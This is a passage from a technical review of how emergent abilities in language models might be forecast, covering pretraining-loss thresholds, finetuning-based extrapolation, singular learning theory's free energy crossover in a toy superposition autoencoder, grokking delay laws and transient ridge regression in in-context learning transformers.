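A bend in accuracy might come from the scoring rule, as in some of the arithmetic results. Du and colleagues therefore also scored the checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval by the probability of the correct option and by the Brier score. The probability of the correct option also bent at the threshold.

The Brier score needs more care, because it was already improving before the threshold. A model that always gives option A a probability of 1 is right a quarter of the time and has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each of the four options 0.25 scores 0.75. A model can therefore improve its score from 1.5 to 0.75 by becoming less confident, without knowing any more about the questions. Du and colleagues take 0.75 as the level of chance, and no checkpoint beat it before the threshold. They suspect that the same effect explains why LaMDA's jumps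 disappeared under the Brier score in the paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo. On their reading of that plot, only the largest LaMDA model beat the guessing baseline, but this reading depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues had normalised the score.

The check did not cover GSM8K, where the scoring rule is most likely to matter. Maths problems take several steps, so the argument about multi-digit sums applies to them too, and *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) makes that argument for multi-step tasks in general. Du and colleagues' own rank correlations between loss and score add to the doubt. Across the same checkpoints, the correlation is −0.80 on MMLU but −0.975 on GSM8K, close to the values on the tests that improve from the start. Where scores are truly flat, their ranks are noise, which weakens the correlation, as on MMLU. The stronger correlation on GSM8K suggests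 that scores there were already rising before the loss fell to 2.2, by amounts too small to see on the plot.

The bend in MMLU scores looks real. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also found that it persists under a probability-based score, using a different family of models. Its cause is less clear. The format alone does not produce the flat stretch, because RACE, a reading test, has almost the same multiple-choice format, with worked examples in the prompt, and its scores improve from the start. Du and colleagues attribute the flat stretch to difficulty, since RACE supplies the article that contains the answer, while MMLU requires the model to know it.

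### Solving for model size

The two formulas combine into a forecast of the size at which a task switches on. Setting L(N) equal to η gives (N₀/N)^α = η − L∞, and therefore

N* = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

Du and colleagues derive this expression to explain why plots against model size show a threshold. For example, with the loss threshold of 2.2 and invented values for the rest (L∞ = 1.7, α = 0.25 and N₀ = 100 million), the loss must come within 0.5 of its floor. Since 0.5⁻⁴ = 16, the ability appears at 16 × 100 million, or 1.6 billion, parameters.

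| Parameters | Pretraining loss | Score on the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million | 2.70 | Chance |
| 400 million | 2.41 | Chance |
| 1.6 billion | 2.20 | At the threshold |
| 6.4 billion | 2.05 | Above chance |
| 25.6 billion | 1.95 | Above chance |

The loss falls smoothly down the whole column, so a forecaster could have predicted the rest from the first two or three rows, but those rows alone were not enough to predict the last column.

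The predicted size is also very sensitive to error. If the true threshold is 2.1 instead of 2.2, the ability appears at 3.9 billion parameters, and if it is 2.3, at about 770 million, so an error of 0.1 in either direction spans a fivefold range of sizes. An error in L∞ has the same effect, and L∞ is hard to estimate from small models because their losses are far above it. The sensitivity is greater for harder tasks, which have lower thresholds. With a threshold of 1.9, the formula gives 62.5 billion parameters, and an error of 0.1 changes this to 12 billion or a trillion. If the threshold is below L∞, no model of any size trained on that amount of text will reach it, and the developer needs more text as well as more parameters.

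So a small uncertainty about loss becomes a large uncertainty about model size and compute. Du and colleagues suggest using the approach to estimate the compute needed for a given score. The estimate is most reliable for tasks whose loss threshold is well above the floor.

### A controlled test of the threshold

Benchmarks are messy, and the lowest possible loss on web text is unknown. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, tested the idea on an artificial task for which they could calculate the lowest possible error. They trained transformers on sequences made by cutting several time series into pieces and interleaving them. Each step in a series is a list of five numbers, produced by applying a fixed but unknown rotation to the previous list. A label at the start of each piece identifies its series, and when a label reappears,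 the model has to continue that series from where it stopped.

The score is the squared error of the prediction, so there is no all-or-nothing marking. Even so, the error on the first value after a returning label stayed high for a long time and then dropped sharply. Four transformers, from 212,000 to 10.7 million parameters, made this transition at different points in training, the larger ones after fewer examples. When the researchers plotted the error against the loss on held-out sequences instead, all four made it at a loss of about 0.065. (The loss here is also a squared error, so the number has nothing to do with the 2.2 above.)

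In one of the tests, the smallest model acquired the ability at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others did, a large gap relative to a threshold of 0.065. This may be because the loss is averaged over everything the model predicts. A tiny network makes larger errors on the rest of the sequence, so its average loss is still high when it learns to use the labels. If so, a threshold estimated from small models will tend to be too high, and the forecast for a large model too early. This is only a guess, because it rests on one exception among four model sizes.

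Daniels and colleagues judge the agreement between sizes by eye and call it qualitative. Their plots are also complicated by the larger models overfitting late in training, which made their held-out loss fall and then rise again. The same loss can therefore occur twice in one run, and a loss value alone doesn't show whether the loss was falling or rising.

Their task also has more than one threshold. The model learned to predict the second value after a label well before the first, at a loss slightly above 0.1, because it could work out which series it was in from the value it had just seen. When the researchers pruned the network to the connections each prediction needs, the two sets had none in common. They found a similar split in a real language model, OLMo-2 with 7 billion parameters, which they asked to translate Spanish into English from two worked examples. When the examples were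 labelled "X" and "Y", accuracy on the first word of the translation rose abruptly at about 50,000 training steps. With the labels "Spanish" and "English", it did not lag behind accuracy on the second word. The model could translate before the jump, which came from working out the task from the prompt. A loss threshold therefore applies to a particular test with a particular prompt, and using it to forecast results on another prompt can give the wrong answer even for the same model.

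### Forecasting before any model has crossed

The method is useful only once one model has crossed a threshold, because η is unknown until then. If Du and colleagues had trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model first, they could have predicted the loss at which the 32-billion-parameter model would rise above chance on MMLU, and used the scaling law to estimate the training compute needed to reach it. Several groups have tried other ways to extrapolate across scale, but each also requires some earlier observations.

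Gadre and colleagues predict an average error over many tasks. They fit

error(L) = ε − k · exp(−γL),

with constants ε, k and γ, and combine it with their scaling law. This predicted the error of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, averaged over 17 tasks, to within 1 percentage point, from experiments that used 20 times less compute. But the 17 tasks are a selection from 46. Gadre and colleagues kept a task only if some model of 154 million parameters had beaten chance on it by at least 10 points, which rules out nearly every task that a forecaster of emergence would care about. They add that the error on a single task can be hard to predict. Their method needs a small model that is already good at the task.

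Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed the standard benchmark scores of 77 public models from 21 families, without training any models themselves. Three underlying quantities explained about 97% of the variation in scores, and one alone explained nearly 80%. Within each family, this main quantity rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Families get different amounts of it from the same compute, so a plot against size would mix up their models, but this method can combine them. It also works for closed models such as GPT-4, whose compute is unknown, because it needs only their benchmark scores.

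Call the underlying quantities S. Ruan and colleagues then predict the error E on a harder task from

log(E/(1 − E)) = β·S + α,

which makes E an S-shaped curve. They report that several supposedly emergent abilities follow such a curve, and that models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 are enough to predict them. The extra resolution helps, since a jump between two distant model sizes may turn out to be a slope when there are thirty models in between. But the equation shows what has to come first. E is scaled so that chance is 1, and at E = 1 the left-hand side is infinite. If every available model is at chance, there is no slope β to fit. At least a few have to be slightly better than guessing.

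Snell and colleagues address exactly that situation, in which every available model is still at chance. Fine-tuning, which makes an ability show up in weaker models, moves the bend to a higher loss, and the more examples they use, the further it moves. They write the score as

score = A · max(E(D) − L, 0) + B,

where L is the pretraining loss, E is now the loss at the bend, and A and B are the slope and the floor. The position of the bend depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

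E(D) = k · (log D)^a + C.

They fine-tune checkpoints of one small model on different amounts of data D, fit k, a and C, and then extrapolate the fitted curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the unseen threshold. They can vary the amount of fine-tuning data at will, and the extrapolation needs no larger model.

Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, an open model series with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. On four benchmarks, the 3-billion checkpoints scored at or near chance and the larger models scored higher. Using only the 3-billion checkpoints, they predicted the loss at the bend to within 0.1 nats on all four. They then dropped the later checkpoints one by one to see how early the forecast would still succeed. On MMLU, it succeeded using models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to score above chance. The factor was 3.9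 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. Some forecasts failed, including one on GSM8K that fell between two successes, probably because of noise.

This is the best evidence that anyone can forecast a threshold before a model has crossed it, but a tolerance of 0.1 nats is generous. In the worked example above, the last fourfold increase in size before the threshold lowers the loss by about 0.2 nats, so a forecast could be off by half that amount and still count as a success. The method also needs a few hundred labelled examples of the task, so it can't be used for an ability that nobody has yet turned into a dataset. MMLU has no training questions, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned on its test questions and scored the models on its validation set.

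Snell and colleagues tried one real forecast, on APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The three Llama 2 models solve between 0.04% and 0.16% of these problems at the first attempt. They predicted that the bend lies 0.15 nats below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model. By the Llama 2 scaling law, reaching that loss takes about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, which is more than a fourfold increase in size. They had no larger Llama 2 model to check this on. They contrast forecasting about four times ahead in scale with the thousandfold reach that OpenAI demonstrated for abilities already above chance.

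Another approach predicts the threshold from the task. *Phase-Transitional Scaling*, a 2025 workshop proposal, describes each ability by an S-shaped curve with a threshold and a sharpness. It reports that data complexity accounts for most of the variation in the threshold (R² = 0.89) and training dynamics for much of the variation in sharpness (R² = 0.76). Over 12 abilities, the curves predicted unseen results four times more accurately than power laws. Power laws are a weak baseline here because they cannot be flat at both ends, so almost any S-shaped curve would beat them on a task where performance starts at chance and levels off.

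The claim about thresholds would matter more, because a forecaster could in principle measure a task's complexity before any model had learned it. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) proposes such a rule for transformers trained on an invented language. Under this rule, the training time at which the transition occurs is proportional to the square root of the number of properties in the language, so four times as many properties would take twice as long. The researchers choose that number when they design the language, but there is no agreed way to count the properties of law or US history. For MMLU, a forecaster would have to estimate complexity from other exams that models had already passed, which again requires thresholds that have already been observed.

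### What one number for the loss leaves out

A model's loss depends on the text used to measure it and on how the tokenizer divides that text. Longer tokens are harder to predict, and so is more varied text. Du and colleagues warn that losses cannot be compared directly between models trained on different collections of text, so another laboratory cannot assume that their threshold of 2.2 applies to its own models. They suggest measuring every model on one public set of text and adjusting for vocabulary size.

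That remedy helps only in part. Snell and colleagues compared two versions of OpenLLaMA that differ only in their training text, measuring the loss of both on C4, a standard web collection. The second version still rose above chance on MMLU and CommonsenseQA earlier, at a higher C4 loss. Snell and colleagues read this as a sign of better training data, and their method correctly predicted which version would come first. But the result suggests that a loss threshold taken from one developer's models may not hold for another's, even when both are measured on the same text. Du and colleagues also cite Shin and colleagues, who found that when the training text changes, a low loss does not always go with good performance from worked examples in the prompt.

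Changing the architecture may have a similar effect. Du and colleagues cite Tay and colleagues, who found that models with the same pretraining loss but different architectures can perform differently after fine-tuning. Du's and Snell's experiments used only transformers of similar design, and both groups say their results may not carry over to other designs.

The other weakness, already seen with sums, is that the loss is an average. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), by Michaud and colleagues, breaks a model's error into a sum over many separate skills. Each skill is either learned or not, and some are useful far more often than others. *Position* (2025), a paper on simple models of learning, recounts the main result that if how often the skills are useful follows a power law, many all-or-nothing steps add up to a smooth scaling law. Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this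 in a small network that learned many artificial puzzles at once.

The average loss can hide a single ability. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens by 2 nats, a huge improvement. The average loss falls by only 0.00002, which would be invisible on a plot of a loss near 2.2. A scaling law can therefore be almost perfect without reflecting the skill at all. Du's models may have agreed so well because they all trained on the same mixture, so each skill appeared equally often in every model's training data and the models learned the skills in much the same order. Under those conditions, the average loss shows how many of the skills a model has learned. Changing the mixture also changes the order, which would fit what happened with the two versions of OpenLLaMA.

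The gap between an average and a single test is visible in 2026 too. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. Its September 2026 data insight on the index puts the growth of the best score at 14 points a year since September 2024, or about seven points in half a year. That is small compared with the score of 167 that the institute gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Over one such half-year, the best score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can all solve, went from 0.50% to 62.7%. The first figure comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*, as revised in April 2026, and the second from its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra. The comparison is loose, because the index is not a pretraining loss and the two scores belong to models from different companies, both with a good deal of training after pretraining. It does show that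 someone who had extended the index perfectly in March would still not have known when scores on the puzzles would jump.

None of these forecasts uses a learning coefficient. Du and colleagues had their models' weights at many checkpoints but report no complexity estimate. Their formula gives the same prediction for two models with the same loss, and this worked in their experiments. An estimate of λ could show whether two such models differ in complexity, or whether λ changes as a model's loss passes 2.2 and it becomes able to answer exam questions. Snell and colleagues leave open the closely related question of whether the fine-tuning in their method speeds up a change inside the model or only brings out an existing ability.

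## A toy autoencoder: computing when one solution replaces another

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) calculated λ by hand for each competing solution of an autoencoder with 18 parameters, and from it the amount of data at which one solution should replace another. They then checked the result by sampling the posterior. Elhage and colleagues had introduced the autoencoder in 2022 to study how a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

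### Six inputs in two dimensions

The network receives six numbers, compresses them to two and tries to rebuild the original six. In every example only one of the six inputs is non-zero. Chance decides which one, and its value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The network computes

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where W is a table of weights with two rows and six columns, and b is a list of six offsets, or biases. The loss is the squared error summed over the six outputs and averaged over examples.

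Each column of W is an arrow in the plane, one for each input. If the first input is 0.8 and the others are zero, the network stores the point 0.8 times the first arrow. Each output then takes the dot product of that point with its own arrow, adds its bias and replaces a negative result with zero. Inputs whose arrows point in similar directions interfere with each other, because when one is active the network also produces a positive output for the other, which should be zero. A negative bias suppresses this interference but also makes the outputs for small inputs zero. Low-loss arrangements spread the arrows evenly, so their tips form regular polygons.

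Three of these solutions matter here. In the hexagon, all six inputs have an arrow. In the pentagon, only five do, and the network always outputs zero for the sixth. The solution that Chen and colleagues label 5+ is also a pentagon, but its sixth output is always 1/12, which is the best constant guess because it is the sixth input's average value over all examples.

The ability here is reconstructing the sixth input. When that input is active, the pentagon's squared error is 0.333 and the hexagon's is 0.048. For each of the other five inputs, the pentagon's error is about 0.016 and the hexagon's is 0.048. Switching from the pentagon to the hexagon therefore roughly triples the error on those five inputs but lowers the average error across all six.

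We can find λ for these solutions by counting free directions, as in the ten-parameter example. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the output, so the hexagon has one free direction and λ = 17/2. In the pentagon, the unused arrow (two numbers) and its bias can also move without effect as long as the bias stays negative enough. That makes four free directions, so λ = 14/2. In 5+, the sixth bias must be exactly 1/12 and the sixth arrow must have zero length, so those three directions are no longer free.

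| Solution | Free directions | λ | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pentagon | 4 | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5+ | 1 | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 1 | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

### The free energy and the crossover

A Bayesian learner compares solutions by the total probability that its posterior puts on the region of parameter space around each one. Before rescaling, this probability is

Z = ∫ exp(−n·Lₙ(w)) · φ(w) dw,

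where the integral runs over the region, Lₙ is the average loss on the n training examples, and φ is the prior, the probability of each parameter setting before any data. The free energy is F = −log Z, with a natural logarithm. The region with the lowest free energy has the most probability.

The volume law for λ leads to a simple approximation for F. If L is the loss at the best setting in the region, we can take a factor of exp(−nL) out of the integral. What remains is an integral of exp(−n × extra loss), to which settings with an extra loss well above 1/n contribute almost nothing. It is therefore roughly the volume of settings within 1/n of the best, and that volume is proportional to (1/n)^λ. Taking minus the logarithm gives

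F ≈ nL + λ log n + constant.

This is Watanabe's free energy formula without a small term in log log n. He proved it for n tending to infinity. The loss term grows in proportion to n, whereas the complexity term grows only as log n, so a simple but inaccurate solution can have the lower free energy only while data are scarce.

Leaving out the constants, the pentagon and the hexagon tie when

n · 0.06874 + 7 log n = n · 0.04819 + 8.5 log n,

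which rearranges to

n*/log n* = (difference in λ)/(difference in loss) = 1.5/0.02055 ≈ 73.

The solution is n* ≈ 445, since log 445 is about 6.1 and 445/6.1 is about 73. The free energies on either side of the tie, again without constants, are:

| Examples n | Pentagon | 5+ | Hexagon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 39.1 | 45.3 | 44.0 |
| 445 | 73.3 | 79.3 | 73.3 |
| 1,000 | 117.1 | 120.5 | 106.9 |
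| 2,000 | 190.7 | 188.2 | 161.0 |

### The prior and the factor of one half

Chen and colleagues predict a crossover at 601 examples, not 445, because they include part of the constant. Their prior is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 for every parameter, so a solution costs half the sum of its squared parameters. The hexagon has longer arrows and larger biases than the pentagon, and it costs 6.38 against 3.62. The condition for a tie becomes

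0.02055 n = 1.5 log n + 2.75,

and its solution is 601. The switch is not instantaneous. By this formula, the odds go from ten to one in favour of the pentagon at about 470 examples to ten to one against it at about 730.

To test the prediction, Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior with a standard Monte Carlo method, using ten random datasets for each value of n. They classified each sample by the number of corners of its polygon and the number of positive biases. The hexagon replaced the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples.

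That is a close match, but it depends on a factor of one half that their paper handles inconsistently. Their probability model is proportional to exp(−½ × squared error), so its negative log-likelihood is half the squared error. When they write down the loss they drop the half, and both their table of losses and the figure of 601 use the full squared error. Keeping the half halves the loss gap and roughly doubles n*:

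| Loss | n* from loss and λ alone | n* with the prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full squared error (Chen and colleagues' choice) | 445 | 601 |
| Half the squared error | about 1,010 | about 1,320 |

The paper describes the sampler as using the probability model with a factor of one half on the squared error. If the formula is accurate, that sampler should have switched solutions at around 1,320 examples. The simplest explanation is that the code used the full squared error. Otherwise the formula is off by a factor of two and the agreement is a coincidence.

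The constant terms matter most when data are scarce or the two solutions have similar λ. At 600 examples, the prior has the same effect as adding 0.43 to the λ difference of 1.5. This effect shrinks only as 1/log n, so at a million examples it would still be 0.2. In the earlier switch from a square (four arrows) to the pentagon, the prior moves the predicted crossover from 327 to 380 examples. Chen and colleagues put little trust in the comparison below 400 examples, where posterior samples often lie far from any known solution.

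The constant also depends on the choice of prior. By the same formula, halving the prior's standard deviation to 0.5 would move the crossover from 601 to about 1,040 examples. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extend the free energy formula to reinforcement learning in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, and point out that changing the prior can delay a transition or remove it. Besides the prior, the full constant depends on the volume law's own constant factor for each solution, which Chen and colleagues leave out because little is known about it.

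These corrections are modest in a network with 18 parameters. The online essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that they may not stay modest in larger networks, because the approximation's errors at finite n could grow exponentially with the number of parameters. Watanabe's theorem guarantees only that the errors become negligible with enough data, and a large network may never be trained on that much.

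### A solution that never takes over

Under the free energy formula, a Bayesian learner does not pass through the 5+ solution on its way from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though the loss of 5+ lies between theirs. The 5+ solution has the same λ as the hexagon and a higher loss, so, ignoring constant terms, its free energy is higher by 0.01361n at every sample size n. Its free energy falls below the pentagon's at about 1,590 examples, but by then the hexagon's is much lower than either.

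Adding the prior does not change the outcome. 5+ has smaller weights than the hexagon, so it beats the hexagon below about 200 examples, but the pentagon beats both in that range. The factor of one half does not change the outcome either, because it scales every loss equally. The posterior samples are consistent with the forecast, since 5+ appeared in them much less often than the pentagon or the hexagon.

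Chen and colleagues found a similar case with five inputs instead of six, where the posterior switches from a square straight to the pentagon. A square with one constant guess has a lower loss than the plain square but never dominates the posterior, as the formula predicts. Predicting which of several better-fitting solutions a Bayesian learner skips therefore requires the complexity term as well as the loss. This forecast is also more robust than the one for n*, which depends on the prior and the factor of one half.

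### What the calculation needs in advance

To calculate n*, Chen and colleagues needed the loss and λ of both the pentagon and the hexagon. They could find these values because they had derived an exact formula for the loss, which let them prove that the polygons are solutions and count the free directions around them. Someone with only a posterior sample from 300 examples would see pentagons, and could not tell from the pentagon's λ of 7 that a hexagon exists or how complex it is.

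Chen and colleagues list 18 families of solutions but do not claim to have found them all, even for this toy network. Counting directions is not enough to determine λ for the squares, so they had to estimate it by sampling.

Errors in those estimates carry over to n*. If the difference in λ were 1 or 2 instead of 1.5, the crossover without constants would come at about 273 or 627 examples instead of 445. Errors of this size are plausible. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) estimated λ for polynomials of degree up to 1,000 and obtained values below the theoretical one, which is about half the number of coefficients. The more likely causes are the estimator and the small datasets of 500 examples each. Lakkapragada suggests instead that restricting the inputs to a short interval lets different polynomials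 compute the same function, but two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval.

The other methods would also have struggled with the sixth input. A scaling law fitted to a Bayesian learner's loss on up to 400 examples would level off near the pentagon's loss and miss the next drop. A loss threshold for the sixth input must lie between 0.0482 and 0.0618, but we can work out that range only after finding the hexagon. A continuous score would not help, because squared error is already continuous. The free energy calculation can predict when the switch will happen before any learner has made it, but only if we already know which solution the learner will switch to.

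### From Bayesian learning to gradient training

To see how gradient training compares with Bayesian learning, Chen and colleagues trained the same network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on a fixed set of 1,000 examples, in batches of 20. They started the runs near a square so that training would pass through several solutions.

Fewer than a third of the 30 seeds produced any transition. In the runs that did, the loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped suddenly, and on each plateau the weights matched a polygon from the catalogue. The estimated LLC jumped at every drop in the loss, a pattern Chen and colleagues call "opposing staircases". In the longest sequence, the network went from a square with one constant guess to the pentagon and then to 5+. Another 400 runs, started from posterior samples drawn with only 100 examples, settled on the same family of plateaus.

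Some of the LLC estimates for the flattest squares were negative, but Chen and colleagues report that the estimates were still in the correct order, and the staircase depends only on that order.

From these results they propose that whenever gradient training moves from one solution to another, there is a Bayesian phase transition between the same two solutions at some sample size. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. But a Bayesian phase transition need not have a counterpart in training, because a barrier of high loss may separate the two solutions, or they may lie far apart.

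Training lowers the loss, so if we ignore the constants, the tie condition has a solution only when λ rises. A transition in which both the loss and λ fell would therefore count against the hypothesis, and Chen and colleagues saw none. After adding the constants, they found a Bayesian counterpart for every transition except two between kinds of square, where the predicted sample sizes were too small for the formula to be reliable. The predicted order also fits, with the square giving way to the pentagon at n* = 380 and the pentagon to 5+ at about 1,590.

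This is fairly weak support, because any sequence in which better-fitting solutions are also more complex would pass, whatever caused it. The hypothesis also doesn't predict which solution a run will reach, and Bayesian learning is a poor guide to that. Chen and colleagues never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon, although that is the clearest switch in their posterior samples. They did see it move from the pentagon to 5+. At 1,000 examples, the size of the training set, the formula favors the pentagon over 5+ by about 30 to 1, and favors the hexagon over either by far more. The forecast that 5+ never takes over therefore held for the posterior but not for SGD training.

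One possible reason is that going from the pentagon to 5+ means adjusting only one arrow and its bias, whereas reaching the hexagon means moving every arrow. Posterior sampling can also get stuck at 5+. When Chen and colleagues ran their sampler with 4,000 examples, most of its chains began in 5+, and only one of those reached the hexagon.

It is also unclear how to convert n* into training time. Elliott and colleagues equate n* with the number of examples that have contributed to an update. By that measure, the 380 examples for the switch from square to pentagon are 19 batches. Yet Chen and colleagues could still see the plateaus when they estimated the LLC only once every 1,500 steps.

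*Almost Bayesian*, by Hennick and De Baerdemacker, partly explains how SGD relates to the posterior. It models the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, and concludes that SGD's distribution near a solution settles into a modified version of the Bayesian posterior that accounts for which settings SGD can reach. The result applies only if SGD settles into a steady state, and an earlier version of the paper (2025) leaves adaptive optimisers, which most developers of language models use, to future work. The steady state near one solution also doesn't show how long a network takes to leave that solution.

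### Waiting times and barriers

In chemistry, the Arrhenius law describes how long molecules take to cross an energy barrier. The waiting time grows exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by the temperature. Lakkapragada tested whether a similar law, with free energy in place of energy, predicts how many steps a network takes to change solution. His hypothesis is

waiting time ∝ exp(β · ΔF),

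where ΔF is the difference in free energy between the solutions before and after the transition, and β depends on settings such as the learning rate.

Lakkapragada's main test used grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later answers unseen ones correctly. He trained 500 small networks to add numbers modulo 53, showing them 40% of the possible sums. Only 168 grokked. Among those, regressing the logarithm of the waiting time on ΔF gave a negative slope but a low R², so ΔF explained little of the variation. He considers the slope consistent with his hypothesis, but the formula as printed implies a positive slope. The formula matches the result only if ΔF is the free energy after the transition minus the free energy before it, the reverse of the definition he gives.

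He repeated the test on 60 runs of the toy model of superposition. The slope was positive when he smoothed the loss curve before detecting transitions, and negative when he used a cruder detection method without smoothing. He calls this experiment inconclusive.

Even a clean result would not have been a forecast, because Lakkapragada calculated ΔF from the LLC after grokking as well as before it. He also left out the 332 runs that never grokked, which are needed to measure false alarms. The hypothesis also differs from the Arrhenius law, which depends on the height of the barrier between two states, not on the difference between the states themselves. Two solutions can have nearly equal free energies and a high barrier between them. Lakkapragada lists estimating such barriers as future work.

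Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, tested the barrier version in a deep linear network with 170 parameters. A penalty on large weights gives this network several stable solutions, and they started it in a worse one. Noise from the random choice of small batches eventually pushes the network over the barrier. The effective temperature is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so the logarithm of the escape time should be linear in the inverse of the learning rate. A straight line fit the results with R² = 0.991 across five learning rates, with 50 seeds each.

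The line's slope gave a barrier of 0.15, but the lowest barrier Ersoy and Wiesner calculated from the loss was 0.003. They attribute the fiftyfold gap to the network's many other directions. However, their correction for those directions is proportional to the temperature, so it should shift the line without changing its slope. An error in their estimate of the noise level would change the slope. Their experiment supports the exponential form of the law, but a forecast based on the calculated barrier would have badly underestimated how fast the escape time grows as the learning rate falls.

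Researchers also disagree about whether ordinary grokking involves a barrier. Ersoy and Wiesner cite one group that explains it by an entropy barrier and another that looked for such a barrier and found none. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) proposes a law without a barrier, in which the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate. Its test used five learning rates, from 0.002 down to 0.0001. Halving the highest rate multiplied the delay by 2.10, close to the predicted 2, but the next halving multiplied it by 3.00, and halving 0.0002 to 0.0001 multiplied it by 2.81. The delay grew faster than this law predicts, but far more slowly than an Arrhenius law predicts. An Arrhenius line through the two highest learning rates implies that the last halving would multiply the delay by more than 1,600.

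## In-context regression: an ability that disappears as the loss falls

A transformer can acquire an ability early in training and lose it later while its loss is still falling. This happens in an artificial task that researchers use to study in-context learning, which means learning what to do from examples in the input without any change to the weights.

Each input is a sequence of 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of eight random numbers and y is a single number. A hidden rule produces y by multiplying each number in x by its own fixed coefficient, summing the results and adding a little noise. The rule stays the same throughout a sequence, and the transformer has to predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs. Raventós and colleagues, who introduced the task in 2023, chose a pool of M rules at random before training and drew the rule for every training sequence from that pool, so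 rules repeat during training but every sequence is new. They call M the task diversity.

### Two ways to find the rule

Ridge regression works out the rule from the examples alone. It finds the eight coefficients that best fit the pairs so far, with a penalty on large coefficients:

estimate = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY.

The rows of X are the x's seen so far, Y lists their y's, σ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. The pool does not appear in the formula, so ridge regression works as well for a new rule as for one in the pool.

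The other solution, the memorising predictor, takes a weighted average of the M rules in the pool. A rule's weight is proportional to exp(−E/2σ²), where E is the sum of its squared errors on the pairs so far. In the experiments below σ² is 0.125, so a rule whose E is 1 larger than another's gets about 1/55 of the other's weight.

Suppose x is one number instead of eight, the pool contains only the rules y = 2x and y = −x, and the examples happen to have no noise.

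| True rule | Pairs seen, all with x = 1 | Coefficient from ridge regression | Coefficient from the memorising predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| y = 2x (in the pool) | 1 | 1.78 | 2.00 |
| y = 0.6x (new) | 1 | 0.53 | 1.75 |
| y = 0.6x (new) | 5 | 0.59 | 2.00 |

The memorising predictor identifies a rule from the pool after one example pair. If the rule is not in the pool, its predictions converge with more examples to the wrong answer, that of the nearest rule in the pool.

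The memorising predictor has the lowest possible average error on sequences from a finite pool, while ridge regression has the lowest possible error when every sequence uses a fresh rule. The two predictions converge as M grows, so a network gains less by memorising. The predictions differ most on the first few pairs, which are too few to determine eight coefficients.

### Generalising, then forgetting

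Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters on pools of M rules, from M = 1 to M = 32,768, and on an endless supply of new rules (M = ∞). Every run started from the same weights and lasted 150,000 steps. During training, they measured the squared error on 512 sequences that used new rules.

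The network ended up close to the memorising predictor with pools of up to 128 rules, close to ridge regression with 362 or more, and somewhere in between with 182 or 256. This boundary is the task-diversity threshold.

In networks trained on 16 to 128 rules, error on new rules first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose to that of the memorising predictor. Panwar and colleagues had noticed this pattern in 2024, and Carroll and colleagues named it transient ridge.

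| Rules in the pool, M | Step with the lowest error on new rules | Behaviour at step 150,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 2,570 | Memorising |
| 32 | 3,180 | Memorising |
| 64 | 9,200 | Memorising |
| 128 | 14,700 | Memorising |
| 256 | 29,700 | In between |

With 32 rules, the network performed best on new rules after only 2% of its training. All five low points fall within the first 50,000 steps, when the learning rate was rising from zero to its maximum, so the steps in the table don't represent equal amounts of learning. Carroll and colleagues trained one seed per pool size, but three smaller architectures showed the same pattern.

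The researchers also compared the runs without using either formula. They recorded every checkpoint's outputs on sequences from one rule that all the pools share, then extracted the main directions in which the outputs varied. One direction separated ridge regression from the memorising predictor. Runs with intermediate pools curved towards ridge along this direction before turning away. Random drift can produce similar curves, so the researchers trust this one only because it coincides with the change in the error on new rules.

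### Loss against complexity

Carroll and colleagues explain the detour through ridge regression by the same tradeoff between loss and complexity that determined which polygon formed in the toy autoencoder. With a small pool, the memorising predictor should be simpler and more accurate than ridge regression, so training should go straight to it. With an intermediate pool, the memorising predictor should be more accurate but more complex, so ridge should come first. With a large pool, it is only slightly more accurate and much more complex, so ridge should last for any realistic amount of training.

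Testing this requires the learning coefficient λ of each solution, but a formula alone doesn't have one, because λ depends on the network that carries out the computation. Carroll and colleagues therefore used their fully trained networks as stand-ins, with those trained on large pools representing ridge regression and those trained on small pools representing the memorising predictor.

The LLC estimates for large pools levelled off at a single value, which the researchers take as the complexity of ridge. The estimates for small pools started below that value, rose with M, and crossed it at about the pool size where the detours begin. The gap in loss between the two solutions shrank as M grew. The explanation requires these trends, but the researchers were surprised that the estimates for the memorising networks stopped rising above M = 32. They suggest that these networks may only partly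 match the memorising predictor.

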